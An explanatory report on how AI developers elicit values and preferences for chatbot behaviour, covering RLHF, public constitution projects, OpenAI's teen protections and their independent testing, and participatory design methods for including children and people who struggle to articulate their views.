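# Eliciting values for AI behaviour from children and others who cannot yet articulate them well

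## What eliciting values involves, and who finds it hard to answer

Developers of AI chatbots decide part of how their systems behave by asking people. They pay workers to compare pairs of answers, collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and sometimes invite the public to comment on written rules. Eliciting values means getting evidence of what matters to people so that a technology's design can take account of it. The usual methods require respondents to read a question, hold a view on it and state that view. Many children cannot yet do all of this. Nor can many people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, or people who do not speak, at least through a survey or website.

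Suppose a researcher asks a ten-year-old whether a chatbot should keep a secret from her parents, and she says yes. Her answer is hard to interpret. She may be thinking of a birthday present, or of a friend whom somebody is hurting, or she may think a chatbot can't pass anything on. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025), a report on UNICEF's consultations with children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries, quotes a child aged 10 to 13 in Sierra Leone who believed that ChatGPT could receive confidential information and "won't tell anyone at all". If the ten-year-old said yes because she believed this too, she might change her answer once somebody corrected her.

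The school study *Ask Me Anything* (2025) put similar questions to real children. It asked pupils who had used a chatbot made for their age whether they would tell it a secret or ask it for advice, and about half said they would. Because the question combines the two, and a child might well feel differently about each, the figure is only a rough guide to how many would share a secret.

Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) came closer to the ten-year-old's case in *Our business, not the robot's*. They invited families at a science museum in Indiana to stamp "yes" or "no" in a picture booklet about a home robot. In one story, a girl called Ellie eats an extra cookie, and families decide whether the robot may tell her parents if they ask. One seven-year-old thought it could. Her mother objected that a robot had no need to tattle, and asked whether the girl would like a robot checking if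 she told the truth. "Doesn't matter," the girl said, and her mother chose "no". The analysis covers only six families, two of them with a ten-year-old.

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents in the United States about invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Most wanted an alert when their child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. These parents may differ from the mother at the museum only because they were considering different secrets, such as a question about starting a fire rather than a cookie.

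Children have a right under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to be heard on matters that affect them, and many already use chatbots. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or an AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which is based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among nine-year-olds the share was 36%, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. A separate survey from March, reported in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found higher chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds, at 58%. In that survey, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Some chatbot users had also come across something they felt was wrong for their age, and only a third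 of them had told a trusted adult.

### Values, preferences and specifications

A value is something that a person holds to matter across many situations, such as fairness or privacy. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as a robot that tells over one that keeps quiet. People often express values through preferences, but inferring the value from the preference takes interpretation. Two mothers in the museum study said no to the robot that reports the extra cookie. One wanted to hear the truth from her daughter, a reason about honesty within a family. The other thought the cookie was the child's own business, which is closer to privacy. A designer who knew only that both had said no could not tell what either would want if the secret were dangerous.

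Writers on AI often blur this distinction. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that definitions of the task varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some papers treat alignment as matching a system's numerical objective to a person's, while others treat it as a broad goal and give little indication of how to reach it.

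Elicitation is any procedure that gathers evidence of a person's values or preferences, such as an interview, a vote, a choice between two pictures, or watching how someone uses a device. A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec.

### Two routes from people to model behaviour

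The first route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The developer gives the model a prompt and shows two of its answers to an annotator, a person who rates, ranks or labels such texts. The annotator picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices, called preference data, and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer an annotator would choose. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high numbers. Annotators do not need to take part in this last step because the reward model stands in for them.

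In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert says that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Comparing answers should therefore suit a ten-year-old better than writing them, but she would still have to read both, notice how they differ and guess what "better" means to the person asking. Developers usually define "better" in detailed instructions to annotators, and Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow those instructions or their own values.

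In the other route, people work on the principles themselves, by proposing statements about how a model should behave or voting on statements that others have proposed. The developer writes the chosen statements into a specification and trains the model to follow it, for example by having another model grade answers against it. Experts can take the public's place. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which the company had previewed with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. It also described safeguards that guide the model to take extra care with several kinds of request, including "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". The ten-year-old's question is close to this kind of request, but she is too young for the principles to cover her. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *An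 updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values.

Voting on a principle requires more abstract thinking than choosing between two replies. A child may know at once which of two replies to "please don't tell my mum" she would prefer, but have nothing to say about a general rule on confidentiality. An advantage of principles is that they specify which situations they cover, which someone would have to infer from a choice between two replies.

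### How a choice becomes a number

RLHF needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The standard one, which Lambert traces to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, gives the probability that a respondent prefers option A to option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB stand for how much each option is worth to the respondent. If they are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If uA exceeds uB by 1, it is 73%, and if by 2, 88%. Each further unit multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 2.7. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. The scale can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good.

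A developer sees people's choices and has to infer the worths from them. If people chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the difference in worth that best fits those choices is about 1. Training a reward model does the same across many prompts at once, adjusting the model's scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

The calculation treats every choice as evidence of worth, even when the respondent did not understand the question. If A is worth 2 more than B to everybody, but half of the respondents misunderstand and pick at random, the share choosing A drops from 88% to 69%, and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8. In the pooled data, the respondents who misunderstood look as if they do not much care, although they hold the same view as everyone else.

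The answer "it depends" causes a different difficulty. Three of the children in the museum study refused both boxes and stamped on the border between them, and Levinson and colleagues scored each such stamp as 0.5. In the formula, 50% means that the two options are worth the same, but some of the children were unsure, some were bargaining with a parent, and some could see that the case had two sides. One seven-year-old, who was far from indifferent, accepted a robot that recognises a voice in order to warn that a brother is coming down the hall, but rejected one that listens while somebody is talking to it. Rating scales for preference data differ on whether they allow a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, that had no tie and so forced annotators to lean one way.

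### Missing words, missing views, missing channels

Limited articulation means difficulty stating one's values because one lacks the words, a settled view or a usable way to communicate. These causes need different help, but they can look alike to an interviewer because each may produce silence, a shrug or an answer that makes little sense.

Some people have a view but lack the words for it. Levinson and colleagues left children under seven out of their analysis after finding that they could not engage meaningfully with the booklets. Yet *Data ownership judgments in childhood* summarises experiments in which four-year-olds thought it acceptable to pass on good information about another person but not bad information, and six-year-olds understood that people keep surprise parties secret. The tasks were different, so the findings do not conflict, but they suggest that part of the obstacle was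 the booklet, with its hypothetical robot and its explanations of sensors. An adult with an intellectual disability can be in the same position. For example, a woman might turn her phone face down whenever a support worker walks past, but not understand a question about "data sharing". She needs to be asked in a different way, such as with a concrete story, two pictures, or a demonstration of one chatbot that passes on what it is told and another that keeps it private.

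Other people can express themselves well but have no settled view, which is often true of adult annotators too. An eleven-year-old at the museum discussed with her father whether the robot could tell someone else what Ellie's favourite cookie was. She recalled first saying that it depended on who the person was, and then that she and her father had both said yes. She finally decided that if Ellie wanted somebody to know, "she would tell someone herself". Her father wondered aloud whether he had swayed her. She was articulate, but she was working out her view as she spoke. Dementia can make this problem harder. A man who still talks fluently might say in the morning that a digital assistant should tell his daughter when he misses his tablets, and in the afternoon, with no memory of the morning, that it is none of her business. Easier words would do little for him or for the girl. It helps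 more to give them time, explain what would follow from each option, ask the same question on another day, and keep a record that shows how their answers vary. A changed answer can also be a considered change of mind. There is more reason to think so in the girl's case than in the man's, because she could say what she had thought before and why she had dropped it.

People in the last group have a view and the words for it, but no means of expressing it. For example, a woman with cerebral palsy who does not speak may follow the whole conversation and have a firm opinion about who should read her messages. She communicates by looking at words on a screen. She cannot express her opinion if whoever set up the screen included food, pain and the names of relatives but left out "private" and "secret", or if the interviewer moves on after five seconds. She needs equipment, the right vocabulary, time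 and a partner who does not finish her sentences. Simplifying the question would be a mistake, since it could remove the distinction she wants to draw.

Using the wrong remedy can do harm that is hard to detect afterwards. If someone with no settled view is given picture cards, their choices will be easy to count but mean little. A week of discussion does not help a person who has no way to join in. The formula for choices hides each failure in a different way. A question that the respondent could not follow pulls the estimate towards indifference, an unsettled view is treated as a firm one, and a person with no way to respond leaves no data, so the average describes only everyone else.

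Telling the cases apart requires trying different formats. If a person's answers are inconsistent in words but consistent with pictures, the difficulty was probably with the words. If they are inconsistent in every format, the person may not have a settled view, though tiredness or a wish to please can have the same effect. One person may also need more than one kind of help. A ten-year-old can be sure about tattling but have no opinion on how long a company should store her conversations, and someone with dementia may lose words while keeping strong likes and dislikes.

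Much of the work on drawing out children's views comes from participatory design, in which the people affected by a technology help to shape it, often by drawing, building or acting out how it might work. Researchers treat what the participants make, and the reasons they give for it, as evidence of what they value. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built chatbots, judged one another's and explained in interviews what made one worth trusting. They generally described confidence, transparency, rules and persona as working together, so changing one could alter how much they trusted the chatbot. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs warranted, while high-school pupils' trust was more conditional, though the two groups also worked in different settings and had different lessons. For at least some of the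 children, trust depended more on whether the chatbot served its purpose than on whether its answers were correct. If the children had only clicked on the better of two answers, researchers would have learned which one they preferred but not this reason.

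## Whose answers shape AI behaviour today

AI companies publish little about the people whose choices train their commercial models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual samples as crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, technology workers and university students. A few projects have documented their recruiting and questions much more fully. Their organisers wanted to hear from a wider public than usual, so the people they missed probably have even less say in ordinary practice.

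### Who takes part

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to give feedback on chatbots for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only adults who spoke English. They ran separate studies in 33 countries to keep those with the most active Prolific workers from dominating the sample. They also matched two larger groups to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Because the age matching began at 18, the samples meant to represent these two countries excluded roughly a fifth of each population.

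The sample still leaned White, Western and educated. The demographic questions covered age, gender, work, marriage, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country but not disability, so the answers would not show whether any participants had an intellectual disability or early dementia.

Earlier the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards letting the public help write a model's constitution, and they note that this one included only US citizens.

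OpenAI calls its own work of this kind "collective alignment". In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to learn which values lie behind people's choices between answers.

### What the tasks demand

The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average. Participants first completed a survey, in which they wrote two to five sentences on the principles an AI model should always follow and a short description of their own values. They also used sliders to rate how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then held six conversations with chatbots. In each, they typed an opening message, read up to four replies and rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued with the model they had rated highest, rated more replies, judged a list of qualities, and wrote a comment on what an ideal conversation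 would have looked like.

Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep each reply to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce participants' fatigue. An adult with an intellectual disability who passed the age check would still have faced more than an hour of reading and writing. The statements of principle averaged 40 words. At five words a minute, someone who does not speak and selects words on a screen would need eight minutes to compose one, whereas half of the participants finished the entire survey of about 20 questions within 13 minutes.

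CoVal participants wrote less but read more. Each saw up to 20 prompts from an imaginary user. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers, then rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria. Someone who completed all 20 prompts would have read 80 answers and 120 criteria. The scale can be hard to use because a criterion may already contain a "not". One item in the published data, for a question about rural Senegal, reads "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country". Its negative rating means that the answer should mention Senegal.

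Anthropic's participants had the seemingly simplest task. They read one short statement at a time and could agree, disagree or pass. This format would be the easiest of the three to adapt because a helper could read the statements aloud, but a child would still need an opinion about a general rule.

### What happens to the answers

Even fluent adults are hard to interpret. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the principles that the 1,500 PRISM participants had written, they found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. By truthfulness, some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant a willingness to voice unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which people cannot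 express by choosing between two replies.

A second researcher independently sorted a tenth of the answers. The two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained readers differ this much over adults' written statements, researchers can expect similar disagreement over a child's drawings or gestures, and need more than one person to interpret them.

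Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter the criteria their participants wrote. They removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, and entries that did not follow the instructions, such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". They kept many entries with bad spelling and grammar. The filtering makes sense for a dataset of usable criteria, but it most affects people who struggle to write. A ten-year-old might well write "I like this", and an interviewer, unlike a filter, could then ask her what she liked.

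About 15,000 criteria remained, for 986 prompts. The researchers released them in two versions, which treat unusual views very differently. In the full version, every criterion that an answer satisfies adds to the answer's score:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people rate a criterion and give it 5 on average, it contributes 5 times the fourth root of 16, which is 10. A criterion rated only by the participant who wrote it also contributes 10 if she gave it the top mark of 10. One person with a strong view can therefore count for as much as 16 people with a mild one. The shorter version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and for not conflicting with one another. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

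These answers are not used directly in ChatGPT. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a way to measure the gap between what a model does and what various people want, and stress that the criteria are the participants', not OpenAI's. OpenAI had already used the underlying study more directly. In August 2025, it compared participants' views with its Model Spec, reported that the two largely agreed, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

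### How much the choice of people matters

The best test of whether it matters whose answers are used would be to train the same model twice, on answers from different people. Collective Constitutional AI came close to this. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a constitution it had written itself. The two performed about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias on a test of stereotypes. Changing who writes the constitution can evidently change the model measurably, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from what the public valued, because the two documents also differed in wording and emphasis.

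CoVal offers some evidence in the other direction. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, from 31 countries, to rank new answers. In both groups, people preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the new participants' choices about as well as those of the people who had helped write them. For these prompts, replacing one group of volunteers with another seems to matter less than the differences between individuals within each group. But everyone in both groups could rank long written answers on a screen, so the result doesn't show what would change if people who can't do this were included.

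The scores matched the crowd's average ranking much better than they matched individuals' rankings, and put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as the average. An average is easier to predict than one person's ranking, but it doesn't show the views of people who disagree with it.

For the same reason, adding teenagers to the usual pool of annotators might achieve very little. Suppose adults value answer A 2 points more than answer B on the reward model's scale, so 88% of them choose A, and teenagers have exactly the opposite preference. If teenagers make up 5% of the annotators, 84% of all choices still go to A, and the fitted difference falls only from 2 to about 1.7. The reward model would still score A higher, even though most teenagers prefer B. Teenagers' views would have more influence if the developer kept their answers separate and used them for a version of the chatbot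 meant for teenagers, such as the one OpenAI now has.

### The rules for teenage users

OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec in December 2025. The original version had four commitments: the model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals; encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help; treat teenagers as teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults"; and be open about what they can expect. OpenAI's announcement mentions experts who saw the principles in advance, but no teenagers. OpenAI has since updated the rules for under-18s and then reorganised the whole Model Spec.

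Experts are the right people to consult on some questions. A psychologist can judge far better than a 14-year-old when a conversation about dieting has become dangerous. But whether a reply is condescending depends a good deal on how it comes across to the teenager reading it, and an adult can only guess at that.

OpenAI turned the principles into a product in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the new mode switches on automatically when users give their age as 13 to 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18. The mode steers pupils who seem to be taking a shortcut with homework towards Study Mode, which offers hints and questions. Parents who link their account to their child's can set study hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that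 it has feelings.

Several of these features involve a choice between conflicting values. Alerts reduce a teenager's privacy for safety, and families at the Indiana museum faced the same conflict when they argued about a cookie. OpenAI limits what the alerts reveal, so it evidently gave privacy some weight. A 16-year-old might balance the two differently, or might want a different balance for self-harm than for an eating disorder.

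Teenagers appear in OpenAI's publications mostly as users. The launch post describes three who built a system that finds earthquake survivors through Wi-Fi signals and one who makes audio games for blind students. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) also states that the company works closely with teenagers, parents, teachers and many kinds of expert. It names several of the expert bodies and describes some of their work, but gives no such details about the teenagers, so a reader can't tell whether anyone asked them about the rules or only about the study tools.

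OpenAI's standing advisers on the subject are adults. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* introduces specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, several of whom know how to build technology that supports healthy development in young people. They advise OpenAI, which remains responsible for the decisions. OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI* describes plans for another council, which will bring together experts on child development, youth policy and learning science to help shape ChatGPT for Teens. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026), published in Education Week, covers a panel from OpenAI's October 2026 public discussion on teenagers and AI, in which an OpenAI executive moderated four outside experts.

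Two days after that event, OpenAI announced a teen AI council in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, which also describes the company's support for Boston Children's Hospital to engage teenagers. The council came too late to shape the original Under-18 Principles, though it could influence later versions. Its influence will depend on whether it sees draft rules and gets a reply when it objects to one, or only tries out flashcards.

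Councils of teenagers can last. The Digital Wellness Lab, which is affiliated with the same hospital, has run a Student Advisory Council since 2022. More than 70 high-school students have served on it, and ten youth mentors help lead the conversations, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, & France Use AI Chatbots*. These students advise on research, not on how a product should behave. Governments have begun to set up councils too. New York launched one on technology in 2025, and California plans to recruit members at events in autumn 2026 and train them the following spring, as Stocktonia's *California recruits teens to help advise on state's AI and technology decisions* (2026) reports. A council suits teenagers who are comfortable speaking in meetings. It is unlikely to include a 13-year-old with a learning disability without deliberate effort, and it does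 not help seven-year-olds.

### Testing the product against adult standards

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, supported a separate mode for minors. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published on the day of the launch, called distinct experiences for young users the right direction and asked for evidence that the protections worked. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the organisation's research institute, the Youth AI Safety Institute, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts from similar accounts before and after the launch. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it for now. The institute is partly funded by the industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it alone controls its findings.

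ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, but it fell short of OpenAI's promises on several other points. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of noticing (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

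These results measure the product against OpenAI's promises and the institute's own standards, not against what teenagers value. The difference hardly matters for missed crisis referrals, but it matters more for some of the other complaints. The institute objected that a button labelled "Show me the answer" lets pupils skip the tutoring, that pupils can escape the study hours set by their parents by deleting a short tag, and that the chatbot still talks like a friend when a teenager treats it like a person. Some teenagers would no doubt agree with all of this. Others might say that choosing when to be taught is their own business. The test can't show how many would say so, because the testers supplied the prompts.

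Testers registered some ChatGPT accounts as adults and used them for many days. ChatGPT never moved those accounts to teen mode, even after the testers told it they were 13. If a child with such an account clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the vote looks like an adult's. Children may therefore already have some influence on how chatbots behave, through votes that nobody can trace to them or interpret in light of their age.

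### Why organisers screen out minors

Money is a large part of why some people's answers are collected and others' are not. Kirk and colleagues paid each PRISM participant about £10.50, at £9 an hour for 70 minutes. Participants also saved the study money by signing up by themselves, giving their own consent and working without help. Most protections for children remove at least one of these savings.

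Prolific and the other large recruitment websites accept only adults, so studies that rely on these sites exclude minors. Researchers can instead recruit minors through schools, clubs, museums or families. The UNICEF consultations and the museum study show that there is no general ban on asking children about AI.

Research ethics rules slow children's participation but don't forbid it. US federal rules for government-funded research on people normally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough to give it, the child's own agreement. Companies that fund their own studies often fall outside these rules, though they may follow them voluntarily. Requiring parental permission can also distort the sample, because a teenager who badly wants a chatbot to keep quiet about trouble at home may be the least likely to return a signed form. Under the US rules, an ethics board can waive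 parental permission in some cases, such as when requiring it would not protect the child, but researchers must justify the waiver and arrange another safeguard.

Data protection law works in much the same way. American law requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information if they are aimed at children under 13 or know that a user is under 13. In the European Union, a service that relies on consent to process a child's data must get it from a parent if the child is under 16, although member states may lower that age to 13. Conversations are hard to protect because a child may type a friend's name or a diagnosis without being asked. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by collecting less. For example, the stamps in the museum booklets showed a child's choice without requiring her to write anything about herself.

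Labour law excludes young children from regular paid employment. In the United States, the minimum age for most jobs outside farming is 14, with limits on hours until 16. A company could not employ a ten-year-old to compare answers every afternoon, as it might employ an adult annotator, but she could spend an hour in a study and receive a small gift. Training a reward model takes a very large number of comparisons, though, and the more of them a child makes, the more her contribution resembles a job.

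Some tasks contain material that children shouldn't see, even if their parents would allow it. Annotators who work on safety may have to read about suicide, abuse and sexual violence. General projects can also involve similar subjects. The CoVal prompts drew on a list of principles that includes one on erotica and gore, and PRISM participants talked about abortion and the ethics of killing after researchers invited them to raise controversial subjects. But a researcher doesn't need such material to ask about homework, flattery or secrets. Even on a serious subject, she can ask a child whether a chatbot should tell a parent about a worrying message, and not show the child the message itself.

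Age limits do not exclude adults with dementia or an intellectual disability, but the legal requirement for informed consent can. Online studies usually obtain consent through a page of text and a box to tick. Many of these adults can consent if someone explains the study in a way they can follow. For those who cannot, the rules may be stricter than for children. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows research that would normally need consent to include an adult who cannot give it only if an approved ethics body agrees, the researcher consults someone who cares about the person's welfare, and the study concerns the condition that affects them. A project on how people with dementia want a digital assistant to treat them could meet these requirements, but a general survey on how chatbots should behave probably could not, even though the same people may use the chatbots.

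## How design sessions draw out children's values

In participatory design, children make something instead of judging chatbot answers or written principles. A child who has nothing to say about how a model should treat users in distress may still be able to draw a machine that detects when somebody is sad and decide what it does next. An adult usually has to state the value that the drawing expresses.

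### Four roles for a child

How much children can influence a product depends partly on when adults involve them. Druin (1999), in *The Role of Children in the Design of New Technology*, described four roles for children, based on earlier research and her own work at the University of Maryland. As users, children work with a finished product while adults observe or test them. As testers, they try a prototype, and adults can change the next version in response to their difficulties. As informants, they contribute whenever the adults choose, sometimes before there is anything to try. As design partners, they are on the team throughout the project, with the same opportunity to contribute as the adults.

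A child who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is closest to the role of user. Members of OpenAI's new teen council will probably be informants, because the company will decide when to consult them.

Informants don't need to know anything about design. Druin describes a team that was planning a children's encyclopedia on CD-ROM and visited daycare centres and preschools to ask children where they most liked to play after they got home. The most common answers were outside and up a tree. The team replaced the usual windows and menus with a drawing of a tall tree whose branches led to the information. The adults came up with this design from what the children said they enjoyed.

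The choice of materials also affects how well children can express the ideas they have. Another team asked children to sketch software that would teach others about food webs, but learned little because the children became absorbed in drawing the animals. When the researchers gave them laminated cut-outs of the animals instead, the children moved them around and explained what the software should do.

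Druin's method, cooperative inquiry, makes children design partners. At Maryland, children aged 7 to 11 met twice a week with researchers from computer science, education, art and robotics. Newcomers started with everyday design tasks, such as inventing a sandwich or improving a milk carton. Some groups used plastic tubes, clay and straws to build a carton that could not spill. Others decided that milk should be more fun and that children should be able to spill it in interesting ways. A survey asking children to choose between two spill-proof cartons would have missed that idea.

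The teams then combined observing how children used existing technology, building rough models of new technology from art supplies, and spending long periods in places with far more equipment than most children had at home or school. Children helped with the observing by drawing cartoon-like sequences with a few words, while adults wrote down what was said and done. The teams highlighted the parts of the adults' notes that the children had also recorded, which drew the adults' attention to ideas they had overlooked.

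Druin shows how such notes became design ideas. In a Swedish school, two seven-year-olds were drawing on one computer. One said she wanted a sun, and the other took the mouse and erased everything. The adults labelled this a struggle for control of the mouse and suggested adding more mice or making software for drawing together. The notes are good evidence that both children wanted control, but weaker evidence that they wanted to draw together, since each might have preferred her own computer.

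Children and adults can take six months to start working as partners. Druin favours this role for children but accepts that no single role suits every project. Partnership also changes the children. In a project with nearly 100 children in Sweden and England, researchers studied the children's journals and found 13 signs that they were acting as inventors in the autumn and 164 in the spring. This is good for the children, but a child who has spent a year as an inventor may no longer think about technology as her classmates do. Universities and companies around the world have since used cooperative inquiry, according to KidsTeam's *Children and Adults Working as Design Partners*, a page about the Maryland team that practises it.

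### Inventing machines that learn from examples

A teachable machine is a system that its user trains, for instance by showing it pictures of a cat and a dog until it can tell them apart. Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Values Reflected by Children during AI Problem Formulation*, asked five children aged 7 to 13 to invent their own teachable machines. The children belonged to a university design team with five adults and had already experimented with teachable machines.

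Each child worked with an adult on a large sheet of paper that the researchers had laid out as a storyboard. Its prompts covered an everyday situation in which the machine would help, what information it would take in, and what it would do in response. They also covered how the machine might fail and how the child would fix the problem. The children then presented their machines to the group while a researcher summarised what they said.

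In the study, a child with the pseudonym Penny designed a bracelet for cheerleaders "to help them stay safe". It would detect who was on the mat, warn them to back up, and check whether anyone was still there. Alan designed a machine that would detect emotions, try to relieve sadness or anger, and reward people when they were happy or excited.

The children gave practical answers to the questions about failure. They proposed giving a machine more data, or thinking ahead about examples it should not respond to. They also expected their machines to do a great deal, such as understand the user's relationships with other people before making a decision.

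To identify the values in these designs, the researchers used the Rokeach Value Survey, a list of 36 values that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. Half are instrumental values, or preferred ways of behaving, such as being helpful, and half are terminal values, or preferred states of life, such as family security. Two researchers separately labelled the five storyboards, two hours of recordings and two sets of field notes, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

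They found five of the instrumental values, of which capability, logic, helpfulness and responsibility were in every design. They also found four terminal values: family security, a comfortable life, inner harmony and an exciting life. They classified Alan's machine under inner harmony, which Rokeach defined as freedom from inner conflict.

The four values that every design shared probably reflect the task more than the children, since anyone asked to invent a machine for an everyday problem will make it capable and helpful. The terminal values, such as family security, are more informative because a child could have designed a useful machine without considering them. The expectation that a machine should understand people's relationships is even more informative and applies directly to chatbots, but it has no obvious place on Rokeach's list.

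Privacy is also missing from the list, even though Penny's bracelet would have to sense everyone near the mat and Alan's machine would read people's feelings whether or not they wanted it to. A researcher interested in privacy would have asked both children about this. A fixed list makes studies easier to compare, but it limits what researchers can report. Dwivedi and colleagues don't say how often the two coders agreed before they discussed their labels, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on who did the coding.

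The same group published a larger study in 2024, with ten children aged 8 to 13 and nine adults. Including more children makes a study less likely to miss a value. Suppose that 30% of children hold some value and would show it in a design. The chance that five randomly chosen children would all lack it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten children it falls to 3%. For a value that only 10% of children hold, the chance is 59% with five children and 35% with ten. A session can show that at least one child cares about something, but the absence of a value from five storyboards is weak evidence that children don't hold it.

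### Photographs, cards and imaginary companions

With photo probes, children share photographs from their own lives and talk about what matters to them and what they find difficult before they are asked to think about technology. A storyboard about a machine introduces technology from the start. In a photo-probe workshop with 14 children from an after-school programme, researchers mentioned robots only after the children had talked about their lives. The children then imagined robots that would help with hobbies, look after the environment, improve their education or enforce "digital well-being".

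Starting with photographs makes a child less likely to just describe a robot from a film. She also needs less imagination at first, because she can point to a picture and explain it. But photographs favour visible things, since a child can photograph her bicycle or a messy park more easily than her worry that someone will pass on a secret.

What adults say before the design work begins can strongly affect the results. In *Participatory Design of AI with Children*, Bai, Judd and colleagues (2023) analysed 60 ideas from children aged 4 to 16 in a design challenge about "rebuilding a compassionate world". The prompts asked the children to think about treating one another kindly and equally and about protecting the environment. Kindness was the main theme of 27% of the ideas, the environment of 17% and equality of 3%. Because adults had suggested all three themes, these figures can't show how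 often children would think of them unprompted. The figure for equality is also uncertain because ideas for helping underserved communities, which made up another 12%, were counted separately.

The individual ideas are more useful than the percentages. One child designed The Listener, a robot dog that learns happy words from its owners and says them back when the owners are sad. Like Alan, this child wanted a machine to comfort people, but with their own words.

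In *UX Values Framing*, a study about museums, not AI, Caelenberghe, Lochrie and Read (2025) gave children ready-made values. They wanted to know how 65 children aged 9 to 18 would like an augmented-reality display, which overlays digital information on real objects, to present artefacts with a colonial history. The children heard an invented story in which a museum had illicitly acquired Tutankhamun's mask, and chose what the museum should do. About half chose to return the mask and display a copy.

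The children then sorted 17 cards with statements such as "You want to know where the object came from". Ranking all 17 had proved overwhelming in a pilot, so they ranked only their top seven. They placed transparent cards over a picture of a museum to show what information should appear, and used other cards to enlarge, hide or scribble on it. Later participants started with the display the previous ones had left, which encouraged them to react to somebody else's priorities.

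Card sorting is easier than inventing a machine, and it produces results that researchers can count. "You want to know the facts about the object" appeared in 21 of the 24 rankings, while wanting to see different people talk about the object appeared in only two. The rankings also show how strongly children felt about a choice. Wanting to see similar objects on display appeared in eight rankings, but the children who chose it usually put it near the top. With first place scored as 7 and seventh as 1, it averaged 5.6, while the object's origins appeared in 18 rankings but averaged 3.1.

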